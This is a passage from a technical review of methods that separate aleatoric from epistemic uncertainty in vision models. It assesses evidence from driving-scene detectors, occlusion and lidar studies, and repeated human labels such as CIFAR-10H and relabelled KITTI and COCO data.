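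But the ensemble's accuracy fell from about 0.86 on FER+ to 0.71 on RAF-DB, so its error rate doubled while its epistemic estimate changed little. Some of the extra errors may come from labelling, since RAF-DB uses seven emotions and FER+ eight. If the rest are real mistakes, the shift harmed the ensemble's performance and the epistemic estimate did not reflect it.

### Scores taken from a detector's features

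The evidence for a successful separation is stronger when the two estimates do not come from the same class probabilities. Kumar, Poggi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*, calculate both from the internal features of a detector. For each detected pedestrian, they compare the features with stored ones from a calibration set. The aleatoric score is the Mahalanobis distance from the average of the stored features, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The epistemic score is a weighted sum of three signals:

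- **Weak local support.** The pedestrian's features have few stored neighbours close by, or the neighbours lie mostly on one side.
- **Collapsed local geometry.** The neighbouring features vary in only a few directions. If they vary equally in two directions, their effective number of dimensions is 2; if all the variation lies along one line, it is 1.
- **Inconsistent layers.** The features change direction sharply from one layer of the network to the next.

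The method needs no repeated runs and adds less than a millisecond per detection. Over 21,324 detections in MOT17, a set of pedestrian videos, the correlation between the two scores was 0.048. This is far below the correlations Mucsányi and colleagues found on ImageNet, although the two studies used different tasks and types of correlation.

Kumar and colleagues then used the scores to choose between five sizes of YOLOv8 for each video frame. A learned controller switched to a larger network mainly when the epistemic score was high, and did not respond to rises in the aleatoric score alone. Compared with always using the largest network, it cut the average number of active parameters by 58.2%, while the overlap between predicted and true boxes changed by only 0.4%. A controller that received only total uncertainty cut them by 44.6%. A larger network may help with an unusual pedestrian but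 may not help with a blurred one, and total uncertainty cannot distinguish the two cases. The comparison would be more convincing if it included the accuracy of the total-uncertainty controller.

The low correlation between the two scores is weaker evidence, because Kumar and colleagues chose the weights of the three signals partly to reduce it. The average correlation was 0.23 with equal weights and 0.047 with the tuned weights. Their text gives a maximum of 0.082, but one of their tables lists values up to 0.197. Two scores can also be uncorrelated without measuring aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty correctly. De Jong and colleagues' argument implies that correct estimates should correlate if unusual pedestrians are also more often hidden, so forcing the correlation to zero would make at least one estimate wrong.

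Papers also differ on which kind of uncertainty a distance-based score measures. Mucsányi and colleagues used a Mahalanobis distance as an epistemic estimate, and Li and colleagues treat it as a standard way to detect unfamiliar inputs. Kumar and colleagues use a similar distance as their aleatoric score, but measure it from one overall average instead of from each class average. They argue that it responds to damaged images and not to gaps in the training data, but a clearly visible unfamiliar object could also lie far from the overall average.

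The aleatoric score rose as the predicted boxes became less accurate, with an average correlation of about −0.5 between the score and the overlap with the true boxes. A measure of how unfamiliar the input is would also rise, so this test doesn't distinguish the two.

Kumar and colleagues' main evidence for the epistemic score is that it fell from 0.57 with the smallest YOLOv8 network to 0.24 with the largest. They interpret this as a sign that larger networks represent the scene better. However, the weight on inconsistent layers in the score's formula also fell, from 0.78 to 0.34, so some of the drop may come from the formula.

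They also state that an epistemic score should rise under dataset shift when image quality stays comparable, but their main experiments do not test this. They drew both calibration and test data from each video, splitting the data by the identity of the person tracked. The results support using the two scores to save computation on familiar kinds of video, but do not show how either score would respond to a new kind of scene.

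### Driving scenes with real and simulated shifts

In *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025) trained one segmentation network on urban roads and another on highways, using driving images from the A2D2 dataset. A small gate network then weighted these two experts for each image. The test data included 1,421 images of scenes that neither expert's training data covered.

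On these images, total entropy was the most consistently well calibrated of the uncertainty scores, while mutual information was less reliable. Theory predicts this for calibration, but the result does not measure how well mutual information would detect an unfamiliar scene. The entropy of the gate's weights was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar scenes, so it would not be useful for detecting unfamiliar ones.

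Mutual information also has a different meaning in this system than in a deep ensemble. The experts trained on different roads, so they may disagree about an ordinary highway because one of them trained only on cities. That disagreement would count as epistemic uncertainty even though the system's combined training data cover highways well. Separate training data make the experts more varied, but their disagreement then no longer indicates that a scene is new to the whole system.

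Pavlitska and colleagues also applied 19 types of corruption to the familiar road images. On these corrupted images, the mixture's errors coincided best with high uncertainty when uncertainty was measured as the variance between the experts' predictions and the combined prediction. This score had been the worst calibrated on both familiar and unfamiliar scenes. The ranking of uncertainty scores under shift therefore depends on whether a system needs accurate probabilities or only a way to detect its errors.

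Simulated scenes give more control over what changes. *MUAD* (2022) introduced a synthetic driving dataset for studying several sources of uncertainty, with 3,420 training images, 492 validation images and 6,501 test images. The training images include day and night scenes. Out-of-distribution objects, rain, fog and snow appear only in the test images, which have separate subsets for normal scenes, out-of-distribution objects and different severities of bad weather.

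*The Robust Semantic Segmentation UNCV2023 Challenge Results* (2023) describes a competition that used this dataset. Entrants submitted a class map and a confidence map for each image, so the competition could reward a network for lower confidence on an unknown object or a snow-covered road. It could not test whether a network's uncertainty was assigned to the right cause, because each pixel had only one confidence value.

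The same images would allow a more demanding test with two estimates per pixel, one epistemic and one aleatoric. An unfamiliar object in clear weather should raise the epistemic estimate, and denser fog around familiar objects should raise both. Because the training set contains no fog, researchers would also need to move some foggy test images into training. The epistemic estimate on the remaining foggy images should then fall, while the aleatoric estimate should still be higher in dense fog than in light fog.

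## Occlusion, distance and sensor noise in road-scene detectors

Researchers usually list distance, occlusion and sensor noise as causes of aleatoric uncertainty in road scenes. Early studies of detectors partly support this view, since the variance head's output rose with distance or occlusion while the epistemic estimate mostly did not. But a variance head learns from the gap between the network's predicted boxes and the boxes people drew, not from measurements of sensor noise, and that gap has several causes.

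### What the head learns from annotated boxes

If t is the true position of a box edge, y the annotated position and μ the predicted one, then

y − μ = (y − t) + (t − μ)

The gap between the labelled and predicted edge combines the annotator's error with the network's. Sensor noise affects it only indirectly, by making the edge harder to locate. The loss pushes the predicted variance towards the average squared gap, so annotation errors and model bias both count as aleatoric.

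Suppose the errors in a lidar's range measurements, the annotators' edge placement and the network's edge placement are independent, with standard deviations of 2 cm, 15 cm and 10 cm. The head then learns a variance of 225 + 100 = 325 cm². Even if all the range noise passed into the network's error, it would account for only 4 cm² of that total. Doubling the noise would raise the total to 337 cm² and the predicted standard deviation from 18.0 to 18.4 cm, a change that an engineer using the head to monitor the sensor would hardly notice.

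According to *Robust 3D Object Detection using Probabilistic Point Clouds from Single-Photon LiDARs* (2025), conventional lidar pipelines discard information about the uncertainty of the raw measurements when they build a point cloud, so a detector can infer noise only from its effects, such as missing or misplaced points. The paper proposes attaching a probability to each point. The 2020 review by Feng and colleagues names weather, sensor precision and annotation errors as separate sources of aleatoric uncertainty, and notes that detectors model them only together.

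The head may not even estimate the average squared gap correctly. Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty*, trained a camera detector on two driving datasets. About 68% of the true values should have fallen within one predicted standard deviation of the prediction, but 99% did. The head also predicted smaller variances on validation images than on training images, although the validation errors were larger. Recalibration can correct much of this. Most studies, however, test only whether the variance is higher for objects that should be harder.

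### Distance for lidar, occlusion for cameras

In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer (2018) trained a lidar vehicle detector on 9,918 frames from KITTI, a collection of street recordings, and tested it on 2,010 frames from other drives. They estimated aleatoric uncertainty in box position with a variance head and epistemic uncertainty with 40 dropout passes. The correlation with distance was 0.537 for aleatoric variance and −0.029 for epistemic variance. The aleatoric correlation makes physical sense because laser beams spread out, so a car at 40 metres reflects roughly a sixteenth as many points as the same car at 10 metres. Along the vertical axis, epistemic variance did correlate weakly with distance (0.202), but the aleatoric correlation was much higher (0.497).

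Their evidence on occlusion is weaker. They found lower variances for box corners facing the lidar than for corners on the far side, but they show this only with examples and give no coefficient. Every vehicle also hides its own far side, which is different from a car being hidden behind a van.

The 2020 review by Feng and colleagues measured both effects for cars in KITTI, using a camera detector and a lidar detector. KITTI labels each object as fully visible, partly occluded or largely occluded. The table gives the correlations for the aleatoric estimates.

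| Sensor and estimate | Distance | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, box variance | 0.090 | 0.485 |
| Camera, class entropy | 0.223 | 0.147 |
| Lidar, box variance | 0.551 | 0.126 |
| Lidar, class entropy | 0.510 | 0.158 |

This is fairly good evidence for the common reading. If the box variance measured only general scene difficulty, it should show similar patterns for both sensors. Instead, the lidar variance rises as the points thin out, while the camera variance rises when objects are blocked from view. The lidar detector works on a view from above, where one car rarely covers another.

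The near-zero figure for camera and distance is less secure because it depends on how the variance is scaled. Distant cars occupy few pixels, so Feng and colleagues divided each variance by the length of the box's diagonal. For example, if the variance falls from 16 for a nearby car with a 200-pixel diagonal to 4 for a distant car with a 20-pixel diagonal, the scaled variance rises from 0.08 to 0.2. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues found that a camera detector's uncertainty rose for objects that looked smaller, which they treat as a sign of distance. The review's camera detector had also been trained on a different driving dataset, BDD100K, so testing it on KITTI involved a mild shift in the data.

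### Pedestrians by day and night

In *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection*, Kraus and Dietmayer (2019) added four variance outputs and dropout to the YOLOv3 detector. They trained it on EuroCity Persons, which contains about 47,000 street images and 218,000 labelled pedestrians. The labels record how much of each person is hidden, in four steps from none to more than 80%.

YOLOv3 predicts boxes by adjusting nine templates of different sizes, and its variances were on a different scale for each template. Kraus and Dietmayer therefore calculated the correlation between occlusion and each variance separately for each template. For box width, seven of the nine correlations were between 0.25 and 0.50 and the other two were close to zero. For height, eight were between 0.14 and 0.45 and one was zero. They call the relationship strong, though even a correlation of 0.50 means that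 occlusion accounts for only a quarter of the variation. They also report that epistemic uncertainty did not correlate with occlusion, but give no figures.

Because variance scales differ between templates, a heavily hidden pedestrian can have a lower variance than a fully visible one whose box comes from a different template. A single variance threshold would therefore not work without calibration.

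The comparison of day and night is informative, although it gives miss rates rather than uncertainties. The table shows the model with both estimates, and lower values are better.

| Training images | Miss rate by day | Miss rate at night |
|---|---|---|
| Day only | 10.70% | 22.68% |
| Day and night | 10.33% | 14.52% |

Adding night images to the training set removed about two thirds of the gap between day and night. By the usual definition, that part was epistemic, though papers often give night driving as an example of aleatoric uncertainty. The rest may come from darkness or from the small number of night images (about 7,000). On night images, the epistemic estimate should have been lower for the model trained with such images than for the model trained without them. Kraus and Dietmayer did not report this comparison, which would have been a good test of the estimates.

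### Errors and rare cases in the variance output

In a 2018 study, Feng and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty fell as predicted boxes overlapped more with the annotated ones, while aleatoric uncertainty had little relation to accuracy. The aleatoric result is odd because the head that produces this estimate is trained to predict the size of the error. Later detectors did not reproduce that result. *Gaussian YOLOv3* (2019) reports that the average predicted variance for cars fell as overlap rose, on both KITTI and BDD100K. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues looked for the relationship because earlier work had denied it, and found it on the same two datasets. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026), which uses a recent 3D detector on KITTI, reports that predicted uncertainty and actual error both tend to grow with distance. High uncertainty on badly placed boxes therefore does not show that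 an estimate is epistemic.

A second lidar paper contains stronger evidence that the two kinds of uncertainty mix. In *Leveraging Heteroscedastic Aleatoric Uncertainties for Robust Real-Time LiDAR 3D Object Detection*, Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018) gave their detector a variance output for each car's heading. Most predicted headings were close to 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, and the predicted variance grew as headings moved away from these angles, with a correlation of 0.99. The trend is clear, although the correlation was calculated from averages over groups of cars, which hide the scatter between individual cars.

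They assume the cause is the training data, in which most cars point in those four directions. If so, more recordings of cars at other angles would reduce the variance, and an output labelled aleatoric reflects a lack of training data. The network's encoding of headings does not explain the pattern. The network predicts cos θ and sin θ, and a small error in θ with variance v gives them variances of about v sin² θ and v cos² θ, which add up to v at every angle. Cars at unusual angles could also be harder for other reasons, for example if many are turning at junctions and partly hidden. Nobody has retrained the detector on evenly spread headings to test this.

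The epistemic estimates also have problems. Besides a box and class, YOLOv3 gives each position a score for whether it contains any object. Kraus and Dietmayer used the mutual information of this score to measure epistemic uncertainty, and found that it was very low over the background and highest at the centres of correctly detected people. They attribute this to the training images, which are mostly background. They judged the measure impractical because it would assign less uncertainty to false alarms than to correct detections.

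### How annotators draw a hidden body

Kraus and Dietmayer suggest that the labels, more than the camera, may explain their occlusion result. When something hides part of a pedestrian in EuroCity Persons, the annotators estimate the full extent of the body and draw the box around it. The network must then predict the width and height of a partly guessed box, so the variance head may be learning how unpredictable those guesses are.

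A different labelling rule could change the variance the network learns from the same photographs. If annotators boxed only the visible part of the body, the lower edge of the box would lie where the parked car begins. That edge is sharp, so the network could learn a small variance for it. If annotators instead used a fixed rule, such as making every box two and a half times as tall as it is wide, the hidden edge would be easy to predict from the visible width. The variance would then be small even though the position of the feet was still unknown.

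The estimate still has some use, because even with perfect labels the position of hidden feet would vary between pedestrians who look the same from the waist up, and the network's uncertainty head should learn that variation. But the correlations between occlusion and estimated uncertainty combine this real ambiguity with the annotators' inconsistency, and cannot show how much each contributes.

*From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) notes that the original KITTI labels contain missing and imprecise boxes, particularly for heavily occluded or distant objects. Variance heads also give high values for these objects. Imprecise boxes would raise the variance directly, but missing ones would not, because the head usually trains only where there is an annotated object. *Learning an Uncertainty-Aware Object Detector for Autonomous Driving* (2019) points out that it is hard to determine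 how much noise each label contains, so one cannot simply subtract it.

### One pedestrian behind two obstacles

Suppose a parked car hides a pedestrian from the waist down, and thousands of training images show the same arrangement. Annotators' guesses about the lower edge of the bounding box vary with a standard deviation of 6 pixels, so the variance head learns to predict a variance of 36 square pixels. The variance between the predictions of ensemble members trained on these images is only 1 square pixel.

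Suppose an overturned trailer, which appears nowhere in the training data, hides as much of the body as the parked car did. The feet are no harder to guess than before, so the aleatoric estimate should stay at 36 squared pixels. The epistemic estimate should rise, because the network has never learned how a body continues behind a trailer. The table shows this intended result and one way it could fail, with all figures in squared pixels.

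| Case | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car, average prediction correct | 36 | 1 | 37 | 36 |
| Trailer, average prediction 5 pixels off, members disagree | 36 | 25 | 61 | 61 |
| Trailer, all members about 10 pixels off | 36 | 1 | 37 | 136 |

For the parked car, the studies suggest roughly the result in the first row. Camera variance rose with occlusion in both Kraus and Dietmayer's study and the 2020 review, and Kraus and Dietmayer saw no such rise in the epistemic estimate. The lack of a rise probably depends on having a variance head, since Kendall's dropout estimates, made without one, were high for partly hidden objects.

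None of these studies tested a rare obstacle in front of a familiar object. The 2018 study by Feng and colleagues offers related evidence for the second row. Epistemic uncertainty about the class of vans and trucks was often high, which they attribute to the small number of big vehicles in the training data. But the rare object in that study was the one being detected, whereas in the trailer example the detected object is an ordinary pedestrian and the uncertainty concerns the edge of a box. Kraus and Dietmayer describe a somewhat closer case, in which mutual information about the class rose for pedestrians standing in front of a bicycle, because the picture had features of both a pedestrian and a rider.

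The third row is the dangerous case. Every ensemble member might have learned that the feet lie a fixed distance below the edge of whatever blocks the view, which works for parked cars but fails for a trailer. The members would agree, so the epistemic estimate would stay low. The variance head would not account for the error either, because it can learn only biases that appear in training. Both estimates would match those for the parked car, but the expected squared error would be almost four times as large.

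It is also hard to predict the aleatoric estimate behind the trailer. The result on car headings suggests it might rise for a rare arrangement, but Gustafsson and colleagues' sine-curve experiment suggests it might stay too low where there are no training data.

A separate score could flag the trailer itself. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) estimates epistemic uncertainty for each lidar point using a statistical model of the network's internal features. Such a score might reveal an unknown object in the road, but not an error in the box around the person behind it.

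### Tests that damage the sensor data

All the correlations so far come from ordinary recordings, in which nobody controlled the noise. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues came closest to measuring its effect in such recordings. They scored the image quality around each detection with BRISQUE, an automatic measure of visible distortion, and found that predicted uncertainty was higher where quality was lower. However, they had no epistemic estimate to compare. Small and distant objects probably also have worse image quality, so this result may repeat the one on object size.

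Recent tests have degraded the sensor data, but mostly to measure accuracy. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) removed up to 90% of the lidar points at random. In its examples with 90% removed, the detector missed almost every object when it used lidar alone. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) reduced the number of laser beams, narrowed the field of view and switched off cameras, then compared the accuracy of different detectors.

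In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) trained a camera detector and a lidar detector with variance heads on nuScenes, a collection of urban driving recordings, and tested both under ten kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. They measured the *miscalibration area*, which is the average absolute difference, over all percentages p, between p and the percentage of true values that fall inside the predicted p% interval. A perfectly calibrated head would score 0, and one whose errors were typically twice as large as predicted would score 20.5%.

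For the centre of the box, the camera detector's score rose only from 4.4% on normal data to 5.1% on corrupted data, and the lidar detector's from 4.7% to 6.4%. On average, the predicted variances still matched the errors fairly well. The variances could have grown as the data got worse, or the errors could have hardly grown, because the measure includes only detections close enough to a real object to count as correct and so leaves out the worst failures. An average over ten corruptions can also hide a large failure under one of them.

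Beemelmanns and colleagues report results for dropout and ensembles only on uncorrupted data. The ensemble scored 28.9% with cameras and 23.1% with lidar, much worse than the variance head. They attribute this to their clustering step, which merged neighbouring boxes in crowded scenes. The comparison is also a little unfair to the ensemble, because they measured its uncertainty only by the spread of its boxes, which leaves out aleatoric uncertainty.

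A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that varies only sensor noise and records both aleatoric and epistemic estimates. Researchers also disagree about which type of uncertainty sensor noise belongs to. *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2025), a safety analysis of lidar detection, lists the sensor's performance as both aleatoric and epistemic. Its table classes noise in lidar data as aleatoric, but its text includes the presence of noise among the epistemic causes.

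The missing experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could add range errors of several known sizes to recorded scans, leaving the scenes and labels unchanged. They would have to include the noisy scans in training, since otherwise the noise would also be a dataset shift. The predicted variance should then grow with the added noise, while disagreement between ensemble members stays about the same.

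Removing points from nearby cars would help to explain why predicted variance rises with distance. A car at 10 metres that has lost fifteen sixteenths of its points has about as many left as a complete car at 40 metres, but its label is as precise as any nearby car's. If its predicted variance rose to the level for 40 metres, having fewer points would explain the correlation with distance. If it rose only part of the way, the rest would have to come from something else that changes with distance, such as less precise labels or fewer training examples.

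## Repeated human labels as a measure of ambiguity

Most driving datasets give each object one class and one box, so the labels cannot show which objects are ambiguous. Asking several people to label the same image can reveal this. If 30 of 50 annotators call a blurred shape a pedestrian and 20 call it a signpost, their votes give label probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. Researchers use this disagreement as a reference for aleatoric uncertainty because more training data for the network would not change how people see the image.

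A common source of such votes is CIFAR-10H, a 2019 relabelling of the CIFAR-10 test images in which more than 50 people independently labelled each image. Mucsányi and colleagues took their human labels from ImageNet-ReaL, a similar collection for ImageNet, and most of their methods reached a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with the entropy of those labels. The radiologists' outlines of lung nodules and the ten labels per face in FER+ served the same purpose.

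### Why votes are an imperfect reference

The entropy of votes from a few people underestimates ambiguity on average. If annotators are equally likely to choose either of two classes for an image, two annotators agree half the time, so the entropy of their votes averages 0.5 bits instead of 1. With 50 annotators, the average is close to 1 bit. Mistakes can raise the entropy, and one misclick among 50 votes gives a clear image an entropy of 0.14 bits.

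Shared conventions can hide ambiguity. If the labelling rules require every half-hidden figure to be labelled a pedestrian, annotators will agree about figures that could just as well be cyclists. Annotators may also disagree about a sharp photograph of a small van because they draw the line between "car" and "van" in different places, and a better camera would not resolve that disagreement.

Annotators may also have more information than the network. Someone who can enlarge the image or watch the frames before and after it may recognise a pedestrian that the network receives as a few grey pixels in a single frame. The votes are then unanimous, even though the network's input does not determine the class. A correct aleatoric estimate for that input would be well above zero, but it would be judged wrong when compared with the votes.

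### Two labels for the same crop

Repeated labels can also help show whether a network's uncertainty comes from the images or the network. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.5 for "pedestrian" on each of 100 blurred crops. The batch could be ambiguous, with every crop splitting annotators evenly, or mixed, with half the crops plainly showing a pedestrian and half plainly not, but the network unable to tell them apart. The table gives the expected number of crops for each outcome.

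| Batch | One label: "pedestrian" | Two labels: both "pedestrian" | Two labels: both "not" | Two labels: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Mixed | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Suppose annotators are evenly split between two classes on every crop in an ambiguous batch, while a mixed batch contains equal numbers of unambiguous crops from each class. With one label per crop, each class gets about half the labels in both batches. A second independent label distinguishes them, because annotators agree half the time on the ambiguous batch and always on the mixed one. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Experts Don't Cheat* with coins that may be fair or biased, and Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) make it in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* with X-rays of bones that may need a cast. A deep ensemble whose members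 all output 0.5 would count the uncertainty in both batches as purely aleatoric.

The same reasoning works for cases in between. Let θ be the probability that an annotator answers "pedestrian" for a particular crop, and let m and v be the mean and variance of θ over the batch. Then

probability that two labels agree = 1 − 2m(1 − m) + 2v

Single labels are enough to estimate m, and once m is known, the agreement rate gives v. When m is 0.5, 50% agreement means that v is 0, and 100% agreement means that v is 0.25, its maximum. At 68% agreement, v is 0.09, which could come from a batch where θ is 0.2 for half the crops and 0.8 for the rest.

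The two labels must be independent given the image, which may not hold for annotators with similar habits. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) accounts for this by letting similar experts share random variation in its model. If a fifth of the pairs in the ambiguous batch always agreed because of similar habits, total agreement would rise to 60% and v would be 0.05 instead of 0. An engineer would then attribute some of the images' uncertainty to the network.

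### Training a network on pairs of labels

Johnson and colleagues turn the argument into a training method. Their network predicts two annotators' labels jointly, so for ten classes it outputs a 10 × 10 grid of probabilities. From this grid one can calculate how likely the second annotator is to answer y, given that the first did. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a student who copies from a neighbour, which helps only if the student does not already know the answer. Their estimate of epistemic variance is

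V = p(y) × [p(y again | y) − p(y)]

This is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 for the ambiguous batch and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 for the mixed batch.

They prove that V equals the squared gap between the predicted and the true label probability, averaged over all images that receive the same output. This requires the pair predictions to be calibrated, meaning that pairs of labels occur as often as predicted. The result holds even if the network cannot represent the true probabilities, so V also includes the model bias that an ensemble's disagreement misses.

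The result also implies that at most a fraction β of the images can have a gap of √(V/β) or more. If V is 0.0005, at least 95% of the images have a true probability within 0.1 of the prediction. If V is 0.01, that range grows to 0.45, which is hardly useful.

Real networks are never perfectly calibrated, so for two classes Johnson and colleagues add a correction that uses held-out pairs. Writing each label as 1 or 0, they calculate

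(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p)

for each pair, where p is the predicted probability. The two annotators' random variation cancels on average, leaving the squared gap between p and the truth. In the example, a pair that agrees gives 0.25 and a pair that disagrees gives −0.25, so the average is 0 for the ambiguous batch and 0.25 for the mixed one. A variance head learns from the square of a single error, in which the noise does not cancel. The correction can need a lot of data, and their demonstration on a toy curve used a million held-out pairs.

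For their image experiment, Johnson and colleagues pretrained networks on CIFAR-10N, which has three labels for each CIFAR-10 training image. They then further trained and validated the networks on half of CIFAR-10H and tested them on the other half. A harder version of the task added classes and scrambled the pixels in the middle of each image. The table shows the average epistemic variance each method predicted and its actual squared error against the annotators' label frequencies, both summed over classes.

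| Method | CIFAR-10H: predicted | CIFAR-10H: actual | Harder task: predicted | Harder task: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's variance was the same on both tasks, although its error nearly tripled. Pair prediction followed the error closely. With an SNGP network, which is designed to account for the distance between inputs, it was as accurate as the ensemble on the original CIFAR-10 labels (94.9%).

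This is strong evidence that repeated labels can correct an epistemic estimate, but only for images like those in training. The guarantee is an average over the training distribution, so it does not extend to an object absent from training, such as an overturned trailer. The experiment also had more than two labels per image, and the network trained on random pairs of them, so one image could supply many different pairs. The network still sometimes overfitted and produced negative variances, which Johnson and colleagues discouraged with an extra penalty.

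### What more than two labels add

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea from the variance of label probabilities to their whole distribution. Their predictor outputs a set of class distributions for each image, as an ensemble already does. They call it *higher-order calibrated* if, among images that receive the same set, the true label probabilities are distributed in the same way as the set. For the mixed batch, such a predictor would output an equal mixture of "certainly a pedestrian" and "certainly not". The entropy decomposition would then correctly give 0 bits of aleatoric and 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty.

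For any higher-order calibrated predictor, the aleatoric estimate provably equals the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over all images that get the same output. The epistemic estimate measures how much the true label probabilities differ among those images. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the data, but it doesn't apply to individual images. If the predictor gives the same output for a plain pedestrian and an ambiguous shape, both get the same aleatoric estimate, which can be wrong for each.

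Two labels per image determine the mean and variance of θ, but not its whole distribution. For example, annotators would agree on 68% of crops in either of these batches:

- Every crop has a θ of 0.2 or 0.8, in equal numbers. The average entropy is 0.72 bits.
- 64% of the crops split annotators evenly, and the rest are plain, half of them pedestrians. The average entropy is 0.64 bits.

Telling these batches apart takes four labels per crop, and even then the difference is small, since all four labels would agree on 41% of crops in one batch and 44% in the other. Two labels are enough if the measure of uncertainty is the average of θ(1 − θ), which is 0.16 for both batches, instead of entropy. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that two labels are enough for a squared measure of this type, the Brier entropy, when there are two classes. They show that a fairly small number of labels also works for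 ordinary entropy.

They offer two ways to use the labels. The first is to train a network to predict the whole set of labels for an image, as Johnson and colleagues do for pairs of labels. The second is to leave an existing classifier unchanged, group images by its prediction and record how the repeated labels are distributed in each group. They report that their method gives meaningful decompositions of uncertainty in image classification.

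The grouping method can require many images. According to Ahdritz and colleagues' formula, about 1,000 images per group are enough to learn the pattern of label pairs to within 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 2) with 95% confidence when there are two classes, and about 8,200 when there are ten. With ten labels per image and ten classes, the number rises to nearly 13 million. These numbers cover the worst case, so fewer images may be enough in practice. Some labels also cannot be repeated. Their example is a patient's health outcome, which happens only once.

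### Existence, class and extent

In detection, people can disagree about whether an object exists, what class it belongs to and where its edges are. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled images from KITTI, Cityscapes, COCO and Pascal VOC (everyday photographs with 20 object classes). Their relabelling covers class thoroughly, but existence and edges only in part.

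Annotation had three stages. Three annotators in turn marked every possible object of a class with a point, and each could see the earlier annotators' points. Two annotators then drew or corrected a box around each point. Finally, at least 11 people chose a class for each box or answered "can't solve", and some boxes, especially unclear ones, received up to 44 answers. Only this last stage collected separate opinions, so the data measure disagreement about class but not about where the box edges belong. Penquitt and colleagues acknowledge that measuring disagreement about edges would require several independent boxes per object, which they could not afford.

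During the class vote, people saw a suggested class, which was the one under which someone had first marked the object. To measure the effect of this suggestion, 11 people labelled random samples of 1,000 objects without it. On average, 11% of votes on KITTI, 16% on Pascal VOC and 17% on Cityscapes differed from the suggested class. On COCO, the average ranged from 8% for indoor objects to 27% for kitchen objects. Exact ties for the most popular class were rare in the full data, at 0.62% of boxes on COCO and less than 0.1% on the other three datasets.

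The suggestion sometimes hid disagreement. It raised the average share of votes for the suggested class from 73% to 90% for kitchen objects, but had no such effect on KITTI. For a single object with two possible classes, the same rise would lower the entropy of the votes from 0.84 to about 0.47 bits. Penquitt and colleagues' correction for this bias lowered the kitchen figure to 81%, still above the 73% without a suggestion.

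Adding a class label to an existing box takes much less work than finding the object and drawing the box. Each answer took about two seconds with a suggested label, so a second label for all 65,711 boxes in the relabelled KITTI data would take about 36 hours. Voting without a suggestion took roughly twice as long. Even at that slower pace, the extra labels for pair prediction would cost less than €350 at the project's rate of €4.50 an hour.

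### A second look and a second opinion

Most differences between the old and new annotations came from objects the original annotators left out. The table gives the number of annotated objects before and after relabelling, and the share of visible objects that experts found unannotated in samples of each version.

| Dataset | Objects before | Objects after | Missing before | Missing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
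| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | 13.1% | 6.1% |

Some objects were missing for reasons other than annotator error. KITTI's annotators deliberately left some regions unlabelled, and COCO's sometimes drew one box around a crowd. When Penquitt and colleagues excluded KITTI's unlabelled regions, the number of missing boxes in the training images fell from 17,371 to 4,933.

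A second look corrects a label error but does not resolve ambiguity. If one annotator overlooks a distant pedestrian, the two will agree once a colleague points it out, but pointing to a blurred shape will not settle a disagreement about what it is. Two independent labels cannot distinguish these cases, because the labels differ in both. Showing annotators each other's marks corrects oversights, but it also encourages them to accept marks they would not have made themselves.

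Label errors can inflate a detector's aleatoric estimate. If annotators miss 40% of the distant pedestrians in the training images, the network learns to give such figures a 0.4 probability of being "background", and the resulting 0.97 bits of entropy count as aleatoric. Checking the labels would reduce this estimate, though a better camera might not.

An ambiguous object can also be counted as a label error. Penquitt and colleagues count an original class as wrong when the new votes favour another. Their looser setting requires only more than half the votes. If each of 11 votes is equally likely to go to either of two classes, one class always gets a majority, and half the time it will not be the original one. Their stricter setting requires at least 80% of the votes, or 9 out of 11, which the other class would get by chance only 3% of the time. On KITTI, raising the threshold to 80% reduced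 the number of wrong classes from 1,026 to 685. Some of the 341 no longer counted may be vehicles that people could call either a car or a van.

### Box uncertainty from lidar points

Without repeated boxes, another way to find out how uncertain a label is would be to ask how well the sensor data determine it. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Labels Are Not Perfect*, do this for vehicles in lidar scans. They assume that each lidar point comes from the surface of the vehicle's box, with some noise, and use Bayes' rule to work out which boxes could have produced the points:

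p(box | points) ∝ p(points | box) × p(box)

The box has seven parameters: three for its centre, three for its size and one for its heading.

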